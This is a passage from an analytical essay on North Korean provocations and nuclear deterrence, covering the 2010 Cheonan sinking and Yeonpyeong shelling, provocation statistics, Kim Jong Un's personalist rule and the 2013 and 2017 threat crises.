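Lee cut off most trade with the North in May and promised to answer any future attack with force, but he did not order a strike. In July the UN Security Council issued a statement on the sinking that did not name North Korea as the attacker. In August China's president, Hu Jintao, promised Kim Jong Il continued economic support. Jimbo (2011), in *Did Deterrence Against North Korea Fail in 2010?*, thinks Pyongyang concluded that it could go further.

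### The shelling of Yeonpyeong Island

South Korean marines garrison Yeonpyeong, a fishing island of about seven square kilometres. By November 2010 they had been holding live-fire drills there since 1974, including 65 in the previous four years, and North Korea had never answered one with an attack. On the morning of 23 November, North Korea warned that it would act if that day's drill went ahead. Kim Jong Il visited gun positions across the water the same morning, according to the United Nations Command's *Special investigation into the Korean People's Army attack on Yeonpyeong-Do* (2010). The marines held the drill anyway, firing south-west into waters that the South patrols and the North claims.

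At 2.34 p.m., as the drill was ending, North Korean guns and rocket launchers opened fire. In twelve minutes about 60 shells and rockets hit the island, some in the village, and another 90 fell in the sea. The attack caught the marines in the open. At 2.47 they fired 30 rounds back at Mu-do, a nearby North Korean island, because they already had target data for it. They did not know that a naval radar station had traced the attack to a different place, Gaemeori, and at 3.06 they fired 20 more rounds at Mu-do. North Korea fired about 20 more between 3.11 and 3.29, and at 3.25 the marines fired 30 at Gaemeori. Two marines and two civilians died and 68 people were hurt. Nobody outside North Korea knows what its losses were.

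At 3.48 South Korea sent a message saying, "If your side stops firing, our side will also stop the counter-fire." Schelling thought every threat needed this kind of assurance. But the last North Korean shell had landed 19 minutes earlier, so the message can only have helped to prevent further firing. Restraint on both sides did more. South Korean fighters flew to the area but did not bomb, and American forces took no part in the counter-fire. Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, later wrote that Seoul's original plans for retaliation included aircraft and seemed disproportionate to Washington, which spent several days persuading its ally to hold back. North Korea could stop because it had made its point. It admitted this attack the same day, boasting of a "prompt powerful strike".

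On 20 December the South repeated the drill on Yeonpyeong with fighter jets in the air. North Korea had threatened a heavier attack, but it did not fire and said the drill was not worth a reaction. By then a new South Korean defence minister had promised to answer another shelling with air strikes, which may have deterred the North. China was also making unusual efforts to calm the crisis.

### The stability–instability paradox

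Jimbo concluded that in 2010 deterrence had failed but escalation control had succeeded. He saw this as an example of the stability–instability paradox, the claim that when nuclear war is deterred, smaller attacks become safer and so more likely. Narang and Panda (2017) explain the reasoning in *Nuclear Stability, Conventional Instability*. When two enemies can each retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked, starting a nuclear war would be suicidal for either, so both have reason to stop a small fight from growing. An attacker who knows this can expect only a small reply to a small attack, and the government less afraid of risk gains most.

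In the previous section's calculation for small attacks, a ruler who valued the status quo at 60 would accept a risk of war of up to about 8% for a concession worth 5. Suppose Kim puts the risk of war at 10% before he has nuclear weapons and 6% afterwards, because his enemies have become more cautious. He would then accept an attack he would have rejected without them. But nuclear weapons may also make his position more secure. If the status quo becomes worth 90 to him, the limit drops to about 5% and he would reject the attack again. The reasoning behind the paradox is sound, but it does not show which effect is larger.

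Its starting conditions were also not met in 2010. North Korea had no second-strike capability, and as Joshua Pollack noted in Arms Control Wonk's *Korea* (2010), most Western experts did not assume that it could fit a warhead on a missile. North Korean artillery already threatened Seoul, and had done so during decades of earlier violence. If fear for Seoul restrained the South in 2010, the nuclear weapons may have added little to that restraint.

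Pollack still favoured the nuclear explanation because of the timing. He cited Victor Cha's point that North Korea had committed no comparable massacre for more than twenty years before the Cheonan sinking, and that the important recent change was the second, more successful nuclear test in May 2009. Pollack admitted that the loss of North Korea's Soviet protector and the aid South Korean governments sent from 1998 to 2008 could also explain the long gap.

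### Counting provocations since 1958

A longer record is a better test than one year. CSIS Beyond Parallel, a research project on Korea, keeps a database of what it calls provocations since 1958. It puts the total at more than 460, though the list had grown to about 490 entries by July 2026. The category covers missile and nuclear tests, hijackings, bombings, exchanges of fire, infiltration and incursions. The entries also include engine tests, balloons full of rubbish and the release of a photograph of a submarine.

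| | 1958 until the first nuclear test | From the first nuclear test to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | about 160 | about 330 |
| Missile and satellite launches | 21 | about 224 |
| Balloons carrying rubbish | none | 32 |
| Everything else | about 140 | about 75 |
| People killed in North Korean attacks | more than 300 | 50 |
| Deadliest attack | Korean Air Flight 858, 115 dead | Cheonan, 46 dead |

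Missile tests account for most of the growth. Kim Jong Un has tested far more often than his father did, and each launch, or each day of launches, usually gets its own entry whether or not it endangers anyone. CSIS Beyond Parallel's *DPRK Provocations Possible Around South Korean Elections* found two peaks, in 1966–69 and 2012–17, but the events in them were very different. In 1968 alone, North Korean attacks killed 170 South Koreans and 17 American soldiers, by the count in Gause (2015), *North Korea's Provocation and Escalation Calculus*, while the later peak consisted mostly of missile launches that landed in the sea.

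Entries also do not match events one to one. A landing of 120 commandos in 1968 has five entries, one for each day, while a single entry covers the roughly 25 missiles fired on 2 November 2022. Some violent incidents have no entry, including two from 2020. In May of that year the two armies exchanged gunfire across the border, and a UN inquiry found that both had breached the armistice, as CTV News reported in *UN probe*. In September North Korean troops shot dead a South Korean fisheries official they had found adrift in North Korean waters.

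Deaths are a better measure of danger than the number of entries, but the comparison depends on the years chosen. Most of the killing before the first nuclear test took place between 1966 and 1987, and nuclear-armed North Korea looks restrained compared with that period. Between the airliner bombing of 1987 and the first nuclear test, the entries include the deaths of only six South Korean sailors and one American airman, though more than a dozen other South Koreans died in the 1996 hunt for a stranded submarine's crew. The 50 deaths in 2010 are an increase over those years, but they all came from two attacks eight months apart.

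The years since 2010 fit the simple form of the paradox less well. North Korea has tested four more nuclear weapons and built missiles that can reach the United States. If a stronger arsenal emboldened it, limited attacks should have become more frequent or more deadly, but the database records no deaths in the South after Yeonpyeong.

Narang and Panda offer a version that fits better, arguing that new nuclear powers often test what their weapons will let them do, fail, and give up after their enemies adapt. Their example is Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within about a year, it had sent troops across the line dividing Kashmir, near Kargil. India drove them back, though it took care not to send its own aircraft or troops across the line, and Pakistan has not tried to seize territory there since. But Pakistan had tried much the same thing in 1965, without nuclear weapons,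 and had also failed. Militants it sponsored also went on to attack Indian cities, so India's adaptation changed the form of the violence without ending it. The theory is also hard to test, because attacks that may first rise and then fall would fit almost any record.

### Rival explanations of 2010

Some writers think North Korea carried out the attacks because it expected its nuclear weapons to deter retaliation. Writers have also pointed to the succession to Kim Jong Il, the disputed sea border and the regime's weakness at home.

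Kim Jong Il had a stroke in August 2008 and began preparing his youngest son to succeed him. Gause, an analyst at the American research organization CNA, notes that one of Kim's most trusted generals took command of the coast facing the islands in early 2009. The intelligence bureau responsible for operations against the South also gained new power. Kim Jong Un appeared in public as heir in September 2010, two months before the shelling. State propaganda linked him with artillery, and Gause thinks the attack helped present him to the elite as a military genius.

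The border dispute explains where the attacks happened, and perhaps when. North Korea's navy had lost a fight near the Northern Limit Line four months before the Cheonan sank, and North Korea justified the November attack by saying that South Korean marines had fired into its waters. At home, a botched currency reform had cost senior officers money and put the succession at risk. Gause, relying partly on defectors, writes that Kim let an angry military take revenge in a way that would be hard to trace. *North Korea's insecurity dilemma* (2010) also blames internal crisis and judges that the recent nuclear and missile tests had added little to the North's capabilities.

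These explanations are compatible, because nuclear cover explains why an attack seemed safe and the others explain why the regime wanted one. The best evidence for nuclear cover is that North Korea showed its new uranium enrichment plant to a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, shortly before the shelling, which Jimbo reads as a warning against large-scale retaliation. The sinking of the Cheonan is some evidence against it, because Kim hid his part in that attack and would have had less need to if he was confident that his nuclear weapons would prevent retaliation. However, he may also have been hiding it from China.

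Records of what Kim and his generals said about retaliation would settle most of this, and nobody outside Pyongyang has them. Without them, the explanations can still be compared by what they predict:

- If nuclear cover was the main cause, lethal attacks should have become more common as the arsenal grew. They have not.
- If the succession was, attacks should cluster when a new ruler is establishing himself. Gause finds that pattern in the late 1960s and the 1980s, but his own rule is that attacks come after the leadership has settled, and he concedes that the Cheonan sank in the middle of a power struggle. The years after Kim Jong Un took over in December 2011 brought purges and nuclear threats but no killings in the South.
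- If the sea border was, violence should follow naval defeats and drills near the line. This fits 2010 closely. The line is still in dispute, though, and the fatal clashes have stopped.
- If weakness at home was, economic shocks should produce attacks. The famine of the 1990s was a far worse shock than the currency reform and led to nothing on the scale of 2010.

None of the four explanations is sufficient alone. The defeat of November 2009 and the politics of the succession probably gave Kim his motives. Decades of mild responses had already made him confident, and the nuclear programme probably made him more so.

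### New rules and the landmine crisis of 2015

Before 2010, South Korea answered most attacks with diplomacy, apart from brief exchanges of fire at sea. Gause argues that this restraint let Pyongyang feel in control of escalation. After the sinking of the Cheonan, Lee adopted "proactive deterrence", and after the shelling of Yeonpyeong he replaced "controlled response" with "manifold retaliation". A defence reform plan of March 2011 called for prompt, focused and proportional retaliation, which is hard to reconcile with "manifold". The defence minister, Kim Kwan-jin, promised to punish an attacker "until the source of hostility is eliminated", and by 2013 the military was threatening to strike the North's "command leadership". Abraham Denmark, an American analyst whom Gause quotes, doubted that any of this changed the basic position, because Seoul still had more to lose than Pyongyang.

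The policy's hardest test began on 4 August 2015, when landmines exploded beside a South Korean patrol just south of the border and maimed two soldiers. South Korea blamed the North, which denied laying them. Seoul responded with broadcasts rather than artillery. It switched on loudspeakers at the border for the first time in eleven years and played news, pop music and criticism of Kim Jong Un to North Korean troops. On 20 August North Korea fired across the border near Yeoncheon, and the South fired back about 30 artillery shells. The United Nations Command investigated but did not release its findings, NK News reported in *Findings on N.Korea's August shelling won't be shared* (2015), so the public has no neutral account of the exchange.

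Kim Jong Un declared a "quasi-state of war" along the front and gave the South 48 hours to turn off the loudspeakers. Just before the deadline the two governments agreed to talk, and their envoys met at the border village of Panmunjom for more than 40 hours. Kim Kwan-jin, by then the president's security adviser, led the South's delegation. Under the agreement of 25 August, North Korea expressed regret for the soldiers' injuries without admitting it had caused them, and ended the state of alert. The South turned off the loudspeakers, on condition that nothing "abnormal" happened. It turned them on again in January 2016, after the North's fourth nuclear test.

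Both governments had practised compellence, and both got part of what they wanted. The broadcasts gave Seoul something to bargain with that mattered to Kim and, unlike an air strike, could be withdrawn in an hour. The crisis also showed that the new rules left room for judgment. Despite the talk of manifold retaliation, South Korea waited six days before responding to the mines, and it responded with the broadcasts.

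### The record to 2026

North Korea has continued to harass the South. In November 2022 one of its missiles landed near the sea border and set off an air-raid alert on a South Korean island. A month later five of its drones crossed into the South, and one reached northern Seoul. In January 2024 the North fired some 200 shells into the sea near Yeonpyeong and Baengnyeong, and the islanders had to take shelter. Later that year it sent thousands of balloons carrying rubbish into the South. North Korean soldiers crossed the land border about ten times in 2025, some of them probably by mistake, and withdrew after warning shots. The database's entries for 2026, which run to early July, are all weapons tests.

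Lethal attacks have become rarer, probably not by chance. From 1988 to 2010, North Korea killed people in South Korea or its waters in four of 23 years (1995, 1996, 2002 and 2010), or five counting the murder of a defector near Seoul in 1997. If the yearly odds had stayed the same, there would be only a 2% to 5% chance of sixteen years without a killing.

The quiet may have had causes other than the new rules. Kim Jong Un settled the succession, and missile tests gave him a less risky way to attract attention. The two Koreas also agreed on buffer zones along the border in 2018, though the quiet began well before that deal and outlasted its collapse in 2023–24. The strongest evidence that the rules worked is still the drill of December 2010, which North Korea threatened to punish and then ignored. The rules are better suited to open attacks, where the South can see who is firing. Investigators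 took nearly two months to attribute the sinking of the Cheonan, and prompt retaliation for a covert attack like that would mean striking before Seoul knew whom to punish.

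## Kim Jong Un and the theory of personalist rule, 2011 to 2017

Kim Jong Il died in December 2011 and left the country to his son Kim Jong Un, who was in his twenties and had almost no experience of government. Over the next six years he killed or dismissed many of the people who might have restrained him, and he carried out four of North Korea's six nuclear tests. Several political scientists think that rule by one man makes nuclear weapons more dangerous, but there is also a serious argument that a ruler with so much to lose is easier to deter than most.

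### Taking control

After his stroke in 2008, Kim Jong Il used his last three years to build a power base for his son among officials outside his own inner circle, according to Goldring and Ward's *Elite Management Before Autocratic Leader Succession* (2024). In *The Kims Aren't Just Looking at Things*, Goldring studies the leaders' public appearances and finds that Kim Jong Il used them to make civilians much more prominent. Without that change, the generals might have vetoed the young Kim's policies or turned him into a puppet.

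*The Education of Kim Jong-un* (Pak, 2018) describes widespread predictions that older men would soon push Kim aside. Instead, within about two years he had removed five of the seven senior officials who had walked with him beside his father's hearse. He dismissed the army's chief of staff, Ri Yong Ho, in July 2012. In December 2013 guards led his uncle by marriage, Jang Song Thaek, out of a party meeting. Jang had handled much of the country's business with China, and many foreign analysts had taken him for the real power in Pyongyang. Within days, a military court convicted him of plotting a coup and the regime announced his execution.

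In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim's half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died on the way to hospital. North Korea denied involvement, but Sagan (2018) judged in *Armed and Dangerous*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, that Kim had almost certainly ordered the killing. Kim Jong Nam held no office, but as Kim Jong Il's eldest son he could have been the replacement leader that anyone planning a coup would have needed.

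In March 2013 Kim announced a policy of byungjin, or parallel development, which promised both a nuclear arsenal and economic growth. His grandfather had adopted a similar policy for heavy industry and defence in the 1960s and purged a faction that objected. Kim's version included ski resorts, water parks and a promise that North Koreans would not have to tighten their belts again. The weapons programme moved faster. By early 2018, Pak reports, Kim had tested nearly 90 ballistic missiles, about three times as many as his father and grandfather combined. She puts the yield of his largest nuclear test, in September 2017, at 100 to 150 kilotons, or seven to ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Kim met no foreign heads of state in his first six years in power.

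### A party that cannot refuse its leader

Political scientists judge whether a regime is personalist by who controls appointments, the ruling party and the armed forces. Song and Wright's index in *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective* combines ten questions, including whether high office depends on loyalty to the leader, whether he personally controls the security services, and whether he has killed or jailed officers without a fair trial.

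By their account, Kim Il Sung took control of the army before the party. In December 1950, with his invasion of the South failing, he dismissed Mu Chong, the most senior commander with ties to China. In 1955 he purged a former interior minister and set up a force outside the normal chain of command to defend the capital. He drove rival factions out of the Politburo, the party's top committee, after they tried to unseat him in 1956, and by 1968 the party only approved his decisions.

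Scholars disagree about whether to call North Korea a personalist dictatorship because it has a ruling party with a Politburo, a central committee and congresses. In May 2016 Kim held the first congress in 36 years. Some researchers class North Korea as a one-party state like China or Vietnam, and others call it a hybrid of party and personal rule. Song and Wright show how little the North Korean party can do by comparing it with China's. Chinese party leaders took back some of Mao Zedong's power in 1973, and after he died in 1976 they arrested his wife and her allies. North Korea's party could not stop Kim Il Sung from grooming his son to succeed him as early as 1974.

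Song and Wright's data end in 2010, so they do not cover Kim Jong Un's rule. In *Introducing Career Transition Data on Elites in North Korea*, Song, Reidhead and Park (2025) write that Kim Jong Il let institutions compete for influence over policy during the crises of his rule, but that under his son personal rule strengthened again and the institutions went back to carrying out decisions. *Comparative authoritarian institutionalism, regime evolution, and stability in North Korea* argues that the party, personal rule and hereditary succession all help to keep the regime stable. That may well be right, but what matters for deterrence is whether anyone could refuse an order to fire, and a party can help a ruler govern and hand on power without being able to refuse him anything.

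### Who seeks the bomb

Most statistical studies before 2012 found that democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argued that these studies missed a difference by treating all dictatorships alike. They thought personalist rulers have more to gain from a bomb, because it protects them from foreign intervention and, unlike a strong conventional army, does not empower generals who might stage a coup. Such rulers also have less to lose, since no party or cabinet can object to the cost and sanctions rarely affect them personally. On this reasoning, byungjin was a sensible policy for a young ruler who did not trust his officers.

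In a draft of the article, Way and Weeks (2012) tested the argument on data from 1946 to 2009. They treated each year of each regime as a separate observation and dropped a country once it had the bomb. Because scholars disagree about when some programmes began and ended, they ran every test twice, once with dates compiled by Singh and Way and once with dates from Jo and Gartzke.

| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
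|---|---|---|
| Share of personalist regime-years spent seeking the bomb | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| Share for all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of seeking it, compared with other regimes | about 5 times | about 6 times |
| Risk of starting a programme in a given year, compared with other regimes | 2.5 to 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.2 times |

The odds come from models that allow for a country's wealth, military resources and number of neighbours. A badly run programme can last for decades, as Libya's did from 1970 to 2003, and add many years of unsuccessful seeking to the data, so the risk of starting a programme is a useful check. Personalist regimes are also more likely to start programmes, though that finding depends on only 15 to 17 starts and is statistically weaker. Leaving North Korea out hardly changes the main result. Even so, in any given year the great majority of personalist regimes were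 not seeking a bomb.

*Assessing North Korean Nuclear Intentions and Capacities* (Hymans, 2008) puts more weight on how a leader sees his nation. Hymans argues that leaders who both fear outsiders and take great pride in their own country want the bomb for emotional reasons as much as strategic ones. He cites records from communist archives in which North Korean diplomats falsely boasted to Hungarians in 1976 that they already had nuclear warheads aimed at South Korean and Japanese cities. If Hymans is right, Kim is unlikely to trade his arsenal away, but he need not be reckless with it, because Hymans thought such leaders could still weigh costs and benefits when making smaller decisions about their programmes.

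Both theories explain Kim Jong Un's father and grandfather better than they explain Kim himself, who inherited a bomb and had to decide what to do with it.

### A programme that should have failed

Hymans (2012) doubted that North Korea could build a working arsenal any time soon. In *Botching the Bomb*, he counts seven countries that began nuclear weapons projects before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average. He blames bad management more than poverty or export controls, arguing that rulers who prize loyalty and frighten their scientists end up with exhausted staff and false reports.

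His best example is Iraq. In 1987 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the nuclear programme, asked how long it would take to get the first uranium centrifuge working. The leader of the centrifuge team thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, so he told Kamel one year. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first test run. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had no weapons-grade uranium.

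Hymans saw signs of the same trouble in North Korea. Only two of the specialists it had sent to the Soviet Union's main nuclear institute had earned doctorates there. Engineers had built the Yongbyon complex on a flood plain, and water seeped into its basements. In 2012 Hymans wrote that neither of the first two nuclear tests had worked properly. By 2017 Kim had a far more powerful bomb and was testing intercontinental missiles.

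Hymans was right that the programme was slow. By Singh and Way's dates, North Korea held its first test 26 years after starting its weapons programme. But the programme then sped up under a young ruler who was purging his own government, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Sagan credits persistence, skilful engineering and generous support for the scientists, along with foreign help that included centrifuges from the network of the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan. Way and Weeks argue more generally that one man can dominate a state that still has a competent bureaucracy, as Stalin did.

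This success is mildly reassuring about the quality of the information Kim receives, because his engineers must have been able to report failures and keep working. In April 2012 the regime publicly admitted for the first time that a satellite launch had failed. But a failed launch is hard to hide from Kim, whereas a wrong forecast of what Washington will do can go uncorrected until a war has started.

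### How one-man rule could lead to nuclear use

*Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016), a summary of research on Iraq and Libya, warns that personalist dictators can become increasingly dangerous and unrestrained if they get the bomb. Sagan goes further and argues that they are more likely than other leaders to use it. Nobody can test that claim directly, because only the United States, a democracy, has carried out nuclear attacks, both in 1945. The claim depends on how personalist dictators behave in other matters and on whether the same causes would operate in a nuclear crisis.

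One cause is that no one can stop a personalist ruler. Jessica Weeks, who co-wrote the study on who seeks the bomb, described her work on war in On Wisconsin, her university's alumni magazine. Dictators who answer to a party machine avoid wars they cannot win, because their colleagues might remove them after a defeat. Personalist rulers, whom she calls bosses and strongmen, face less of that danger and fight more wars. Kim Il Sung's invasion of the South, for example, nearly destroyed his state, but he came out of it with a firmer grip on the army. Weeks's argument applies best to defeats that a ruler can expect to survive, however, and a ruler who launched a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies would be very unlikely to survive.

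Flattering advisers are another problem. Saddam attacked Iran in 1980 without consulting his advisers, and he consulted only his son-in-law before invading Kuwait in 1990. He forbade his intelligence agencies to report on the United States because he considered himself the expert on it. Sagan worries about how a regime with such habits would handle a false alarm. In January 2018 a state agency in Hawaii wrongly warned the public of an incoming missile, and American officers, who saw nothing on their sensors, quickly reported the mistake. North Korea relies on old Soviet radar and has no satellites to check it against, and an officer there who admits a serious error may expect to be executed. Kim's isolation made matters worse. In his first six years in power, his only significant foreign contacts, as far as Pak knew, were a Japanese sushi chef and Dennis Rodman, a retired American basketball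 player.

Dictators also have reason to fear what happens after they lose power, while a defeated prime minister can usually return to private life. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, notes that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes later lost their regimes and their lives. A ruler who expects the same fate has little reason to accept defeat if escalation offers even a slim chance of saving him.

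If nothing can save Kim, he may want revenge. This motive is the hardest to assess because he would gain nothing from acting on it. He would also need officers willing to obey him when he could no longer protect or punish them, unless he had delegated launch authority to someone more committed. Sagan suggests offering "golden parachutes" to commanders who refuse such orders, promising not to hold them responsible for their leader's aggression.

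### The case for restraint

A ruler's fear of death can also keep him from starting a war, because the more he would lose in defeat, the better the odds he needs to attack. Suppose that a prime minister and a dictator both value success at 100 and the status quo at 60. The prime minister could retire safely after a defeat, which he values at 40. He attacks if he thinks his chance of success is above (60 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 33%. The dictator would lose his life, so he values defeat at 0 and needs a chance above 60%.

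Now suppose that both leaders are losing a war, and that using a nuclear weapon might restore the prewar status quo, worth 60, but would mean death if it failed. The prime minister can still surrender and keep 40, so he needs a chance of success above two in three. If the dictator expects to die anyway, any chance of success is enough. The figures are invented, but the reversal does not depend on them. A strong stake in survival is a good reason to expect that Kim will not start a nuclear war, but it gives little reason to expect restraint in a war he is losing.

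His enemies can change that second calculation. If they convinced him they would leave him in power after a ceasefire, and he valued that at 30, he would need a chance above one in two before nuclear use made sense. But they would be angry and least inclined to offer this assurance when it mattered most.

One-man rule may also reduce the risk of unauthorized use. A ruler who distrusts his generals, spies on them and keeps separate forces to guard against them is unlikely to let any of them fire a nuclear weapon without his order. This protection is strongest in peacetime, before fear of an enemy first strike gives him a reason to give commanders more control over the weapons.

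Sagan accepts much of the case for restraint. A year before his essay on dictators, he argued, also in Foreign Affairs (2017), that deterrence was still the best option for dealing with North Korea. He thought the gravest danger was that the two Koreas and the United States would stumble into a war that none of them wanted. In August 2017 H. R. McMaster, Donald Trump's national security adviser, asked how classical deterrence theory could apply to a regime so brutal to its own people. Sagan replied that Washington should threaten the leader and his forces rather than his subjects, and should make clear that it would use force only against aggression. Brutality at home is weak evidence about whether a leader can be deterred. Kim killed his uncle and probably his half-brother to protect his position, and using nuclear weapons would put that position at far greater risk.

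### Saddam Hussein in 1991

Iraq had no nuclear weapons when an American-led coalition went to war in January 1991 to drive it out of Kuwait. After invading Kuwait, it had begun a rushed attempt to make a bomb from reactor fuel, but Hymans finds that the effort had stalled before the war ended. Saddam did have chemical and biological weapons. He had used chemical weapons against Iran for years, and in 1988 his forces used them to kill thousands of Iraqi Kurds in Halabja.

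Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein not to use chemical or biological weapons, destroy Kuwait's oil fields or sponsor terrorism against the coalition. Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads, and did not use its chemical weapons against coalition troops. But it set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells.

That pattern fits a ruler who was protecting himself. A chemical attack might have brought a nuclear reply or a march on Baghdad, whereas burning oil wells probably would not. But his restraint has other possible explanations. Coalition bombing had disrupted his command, many of the troops he faced had protective suits, and the ground war lasted only four days. The coalition also stopped well short of Baghdad, so Saddam never had to choose between defeat and death. Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that missile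 units had orders to fire chemical and biological warheads if a nuclear attack hit the capital, so his restraint was conditional, but no such attack came.

Saddam had nevertheless brought on this war by invading Kuwait, which no American official had plainly told him the United States would fight for. He misjudged the threat when it was vague, but held back his worst weapons once it was explicit and aimed at him. This record supports Sagan's worry about isolated rulers who misjudge their enemies, but counts against the claim that such rulers cannot be deterred.

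### Mao's China

In the early 1960s American officials worried about Mao much as McMaster later worried about Kim. Mao had told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow in 1957 that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity, but that the survivors would live in a socialist world. His Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize quickly, then caused a famine that killed tens of millions. The Kennedy administration studied ways to destroy China's nuclear plants, and in July 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting together, but Khrushchev was not interested. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first.

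Mao then tightened his personal control. Song and Wright's index rises sharply during the Cultural Revolution, the purge of party and state that he began in 1966. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 of them. The attack was limited, but the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons. After it hinted at a nuclear strike, China's leaders prepared for one and agreed that autumn to negotiate. In 1972 Mao welcomed President Richard Nixon to Beijing. The officials who had feared Mao were right that he would take risks, but he never used nuclear weapons.

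Kim's position makes him more worrying than Mao. Mao ruled a country too large for anyone to occupy, so he had more reason to think he could survive losing a war. Hymans also argues that senior party and military figures shielded China's bomb project from Mao in its early years, and he doubts that anyone could have shielded North Korea's from the Kims.

Sagan wrote in 2018 that the world had faced a nuclear-armed personalist dictator only once before, when Stalin had the bomb from 1949 to 1953. Way and Weeks also class Mao as personalist, which gives the optimists a longer record. In the same issue of Foreign Affairs (2018), the political scientist John Mueller argued that none of the nuclear disasters people had feared had ever happened, so either humanity had been very lucky or the risks had been overstated. Stalin, Mao, Kim Jong Il and Kim Jong Un had nuclear weapons for a combined total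 of about 36 years up to December 2026, and none of them used one in war. But even with a yearly risk of 8%, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of no nuclear use in that time. If Vladimir Putin's years in Russia are included, since some scholars also class him as personalist, the yearly risk that gives the same odds falls to about 5%. The record is therefore too short to rule out a yearly risk of 5%, which would mean nearly a two in three chance of nuclear use over the next twenty years.

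## Threats, the 2017 crisis and the failed summits, 2013 to 2019

Kim Jong Un's government threatened the United States with nuclear attack during two crises, in 2013 and 2017, but did not attack anyone in either. Kim met President Donald Trump in Singapore less than seven months after declaring his nuclear force complete. North Korea makes such threats often and never carries them out, but they still give some indication of what it will do next, much more about missile tests than about nuclear war.

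### The crisis of 2013

In December 2012 North Korea put a satellite into orbit on a rocket that used long-range missile technology, and the UN Security Council tightened sanctions. Kim responded on 12 February 2013 with the first nuclear test of his rule. *Reading Kim Jong Un's Lips* (McEachern, 2017) collects the statements that followed. The army announced that it would no longer observe the armistice and would strike "any targets at any time". The ruling party's newspaper threatened to turn Washington as well as Seoul into "a sea of fire", though few foreign analysts thought a North Korean missile could reach Washington.

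The United States flew B-2 bombers to South Korea during military exercises in spring 2013. North Korea moved two missiles to its east coast, but later removed them without firing them. It also withdrew about 50,000 workers from Kaesong, an industrial park it shared with the South, losing wages it needed. By June it was proposing senior-level talks with Washington.

One technical announcement from those weeks proved a better guide to North Korea's policy than its threats to burn cities. In early April the country's atomic energy department said it would restart the reactor at Yongbyon, and by September satellite images showed that it had.

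### The missiles, Guam and the hydrogen bomb

On New Year's Day 2017 Kim said his country was close to testing an intercontinental missile. Trump, then president-elect, replied on Twitter, "It won't happen!" In March North Korea fired four shorter-range missiles towards Japan, and state media said the unit's wartime task was to hit American bases there. On 4 July it tested its first intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-14. A second flew on 28 July, climbing to about 3,700 kilometres and landing 1,000 kilometres away, according to Beyond Parallel's list of tests. The steep path kept the missile clear of other countries, but on a normal path it could have reached much of the United States.

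On 8 August Trump said that further threats would meet "fire and fury like the world has never seen". Within hours North Korea's missile command said that it was studying a strike near Guam, an American island in the Pacific with a large bomber base. It soon added that four Hwasong-12 missiles would cross Japan, fly for 1,065 seconds and land in the sea 30 to 40 kilometres from the island. On 13 August the US secretaries of defence and state published an article saying that Washington had no interest in regime change, the kind of assurance that deterrence needs. Kim reviewed the plan on 14 August and said that he would watch the Americans a little longer.

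The allies began their annual August exercise a week later, with about 17,500 American troops, down from 25,000 the year before. On 29 August North Korea fired a missile over northern Japan. On 15 September it fired another, which flew about 3,700 kilometres, slightly farther than the distance to Guam. The missile flew in a different direction, but its range showed that Kim could carry out the threat.

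Between those two launches, on 3 September, North Korea set off its sixth and largest nuclear explosion and called it a hydrogen bomb. Estimates of the yield ranged from about 50 to about 250 kilotons. They differ so much because analysts work out the yield (Y, in kilotons) from the size of the tremor (m), and small differences in m matter a great deal. A common formula for explosions in hard rock is

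m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

South Korea's weather agency measured a magnitude of 5.7, which implies a yield of about 46 kilotons. The international body that monitors nuclear tests measured 6.1, which implies about 160 kilotons, and the US Geological Survey measured 6.3, which implies about 290. The depth of the explosion and the type of rock add to the uncertainty.

| Threat in 2017 | Who made it | What followed |
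|---|---|---|
| "Fire and fury" if North Korea kept making threats | Trump, 8 August | North Korea threatened Guam, and the United States did not attack |
| Four missiles into the sea near Guam | North Korea's missile command, 9–10 August | Kim postponed the plan and fired two missiles over Japan |
| To "totally destroy" North Korea if forced to defend the United States or its allies | Trump, 19 September | North Korea did not attack, so the condition never arose |
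| A hydrogen bomb test over the Pacific | Ri Yong Ho, North Korea's foreign minister, 21 September | No such test |
| Shooting down American bombers outside North Korean airspace | Ri, 25 September | North Korea did not fire, and the bomber flights continued |

North Korea fired nothing for 75 days after the September launch, then tested the Hwasong-15 on 29 November. The missile could travel about 13,000 kilometres on a normal path. Snyder, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, counted 23 missile tests that year, of which this was the last. The US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, said the missile could threaten "everywhere in the world, basically". Kim declared that his country had completed its nuclear force. He had not shown that a warhead could survive re-entry on a normal path to the United States, so the declaration was partly a political choice that gave him a reason to stop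 testing and start negotiating.

### How near war came

That winter American newspapers reported that officials were considering a "bloody nose" strike, a single limited attack on a target such as a launch site, meant to frighten Kim without starting a war. Victor Cha, whom the White House had planned to make ambassador to Seoul, objected in private and lost the nomination. In January 2018 he published his objection, asking why a strike would deter Kim from hitting back if he was too reckless to be deterred without one.

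The earlier calculation supports Cha's argument, because a ruler who expects a full attack will take a risk even if it is very unlikely to succeed. The strike could work only if Kim believed that the Americans were willing to attack but would stop after hitting him once. Officials told Congress in February that they had no strategy for such a strike.

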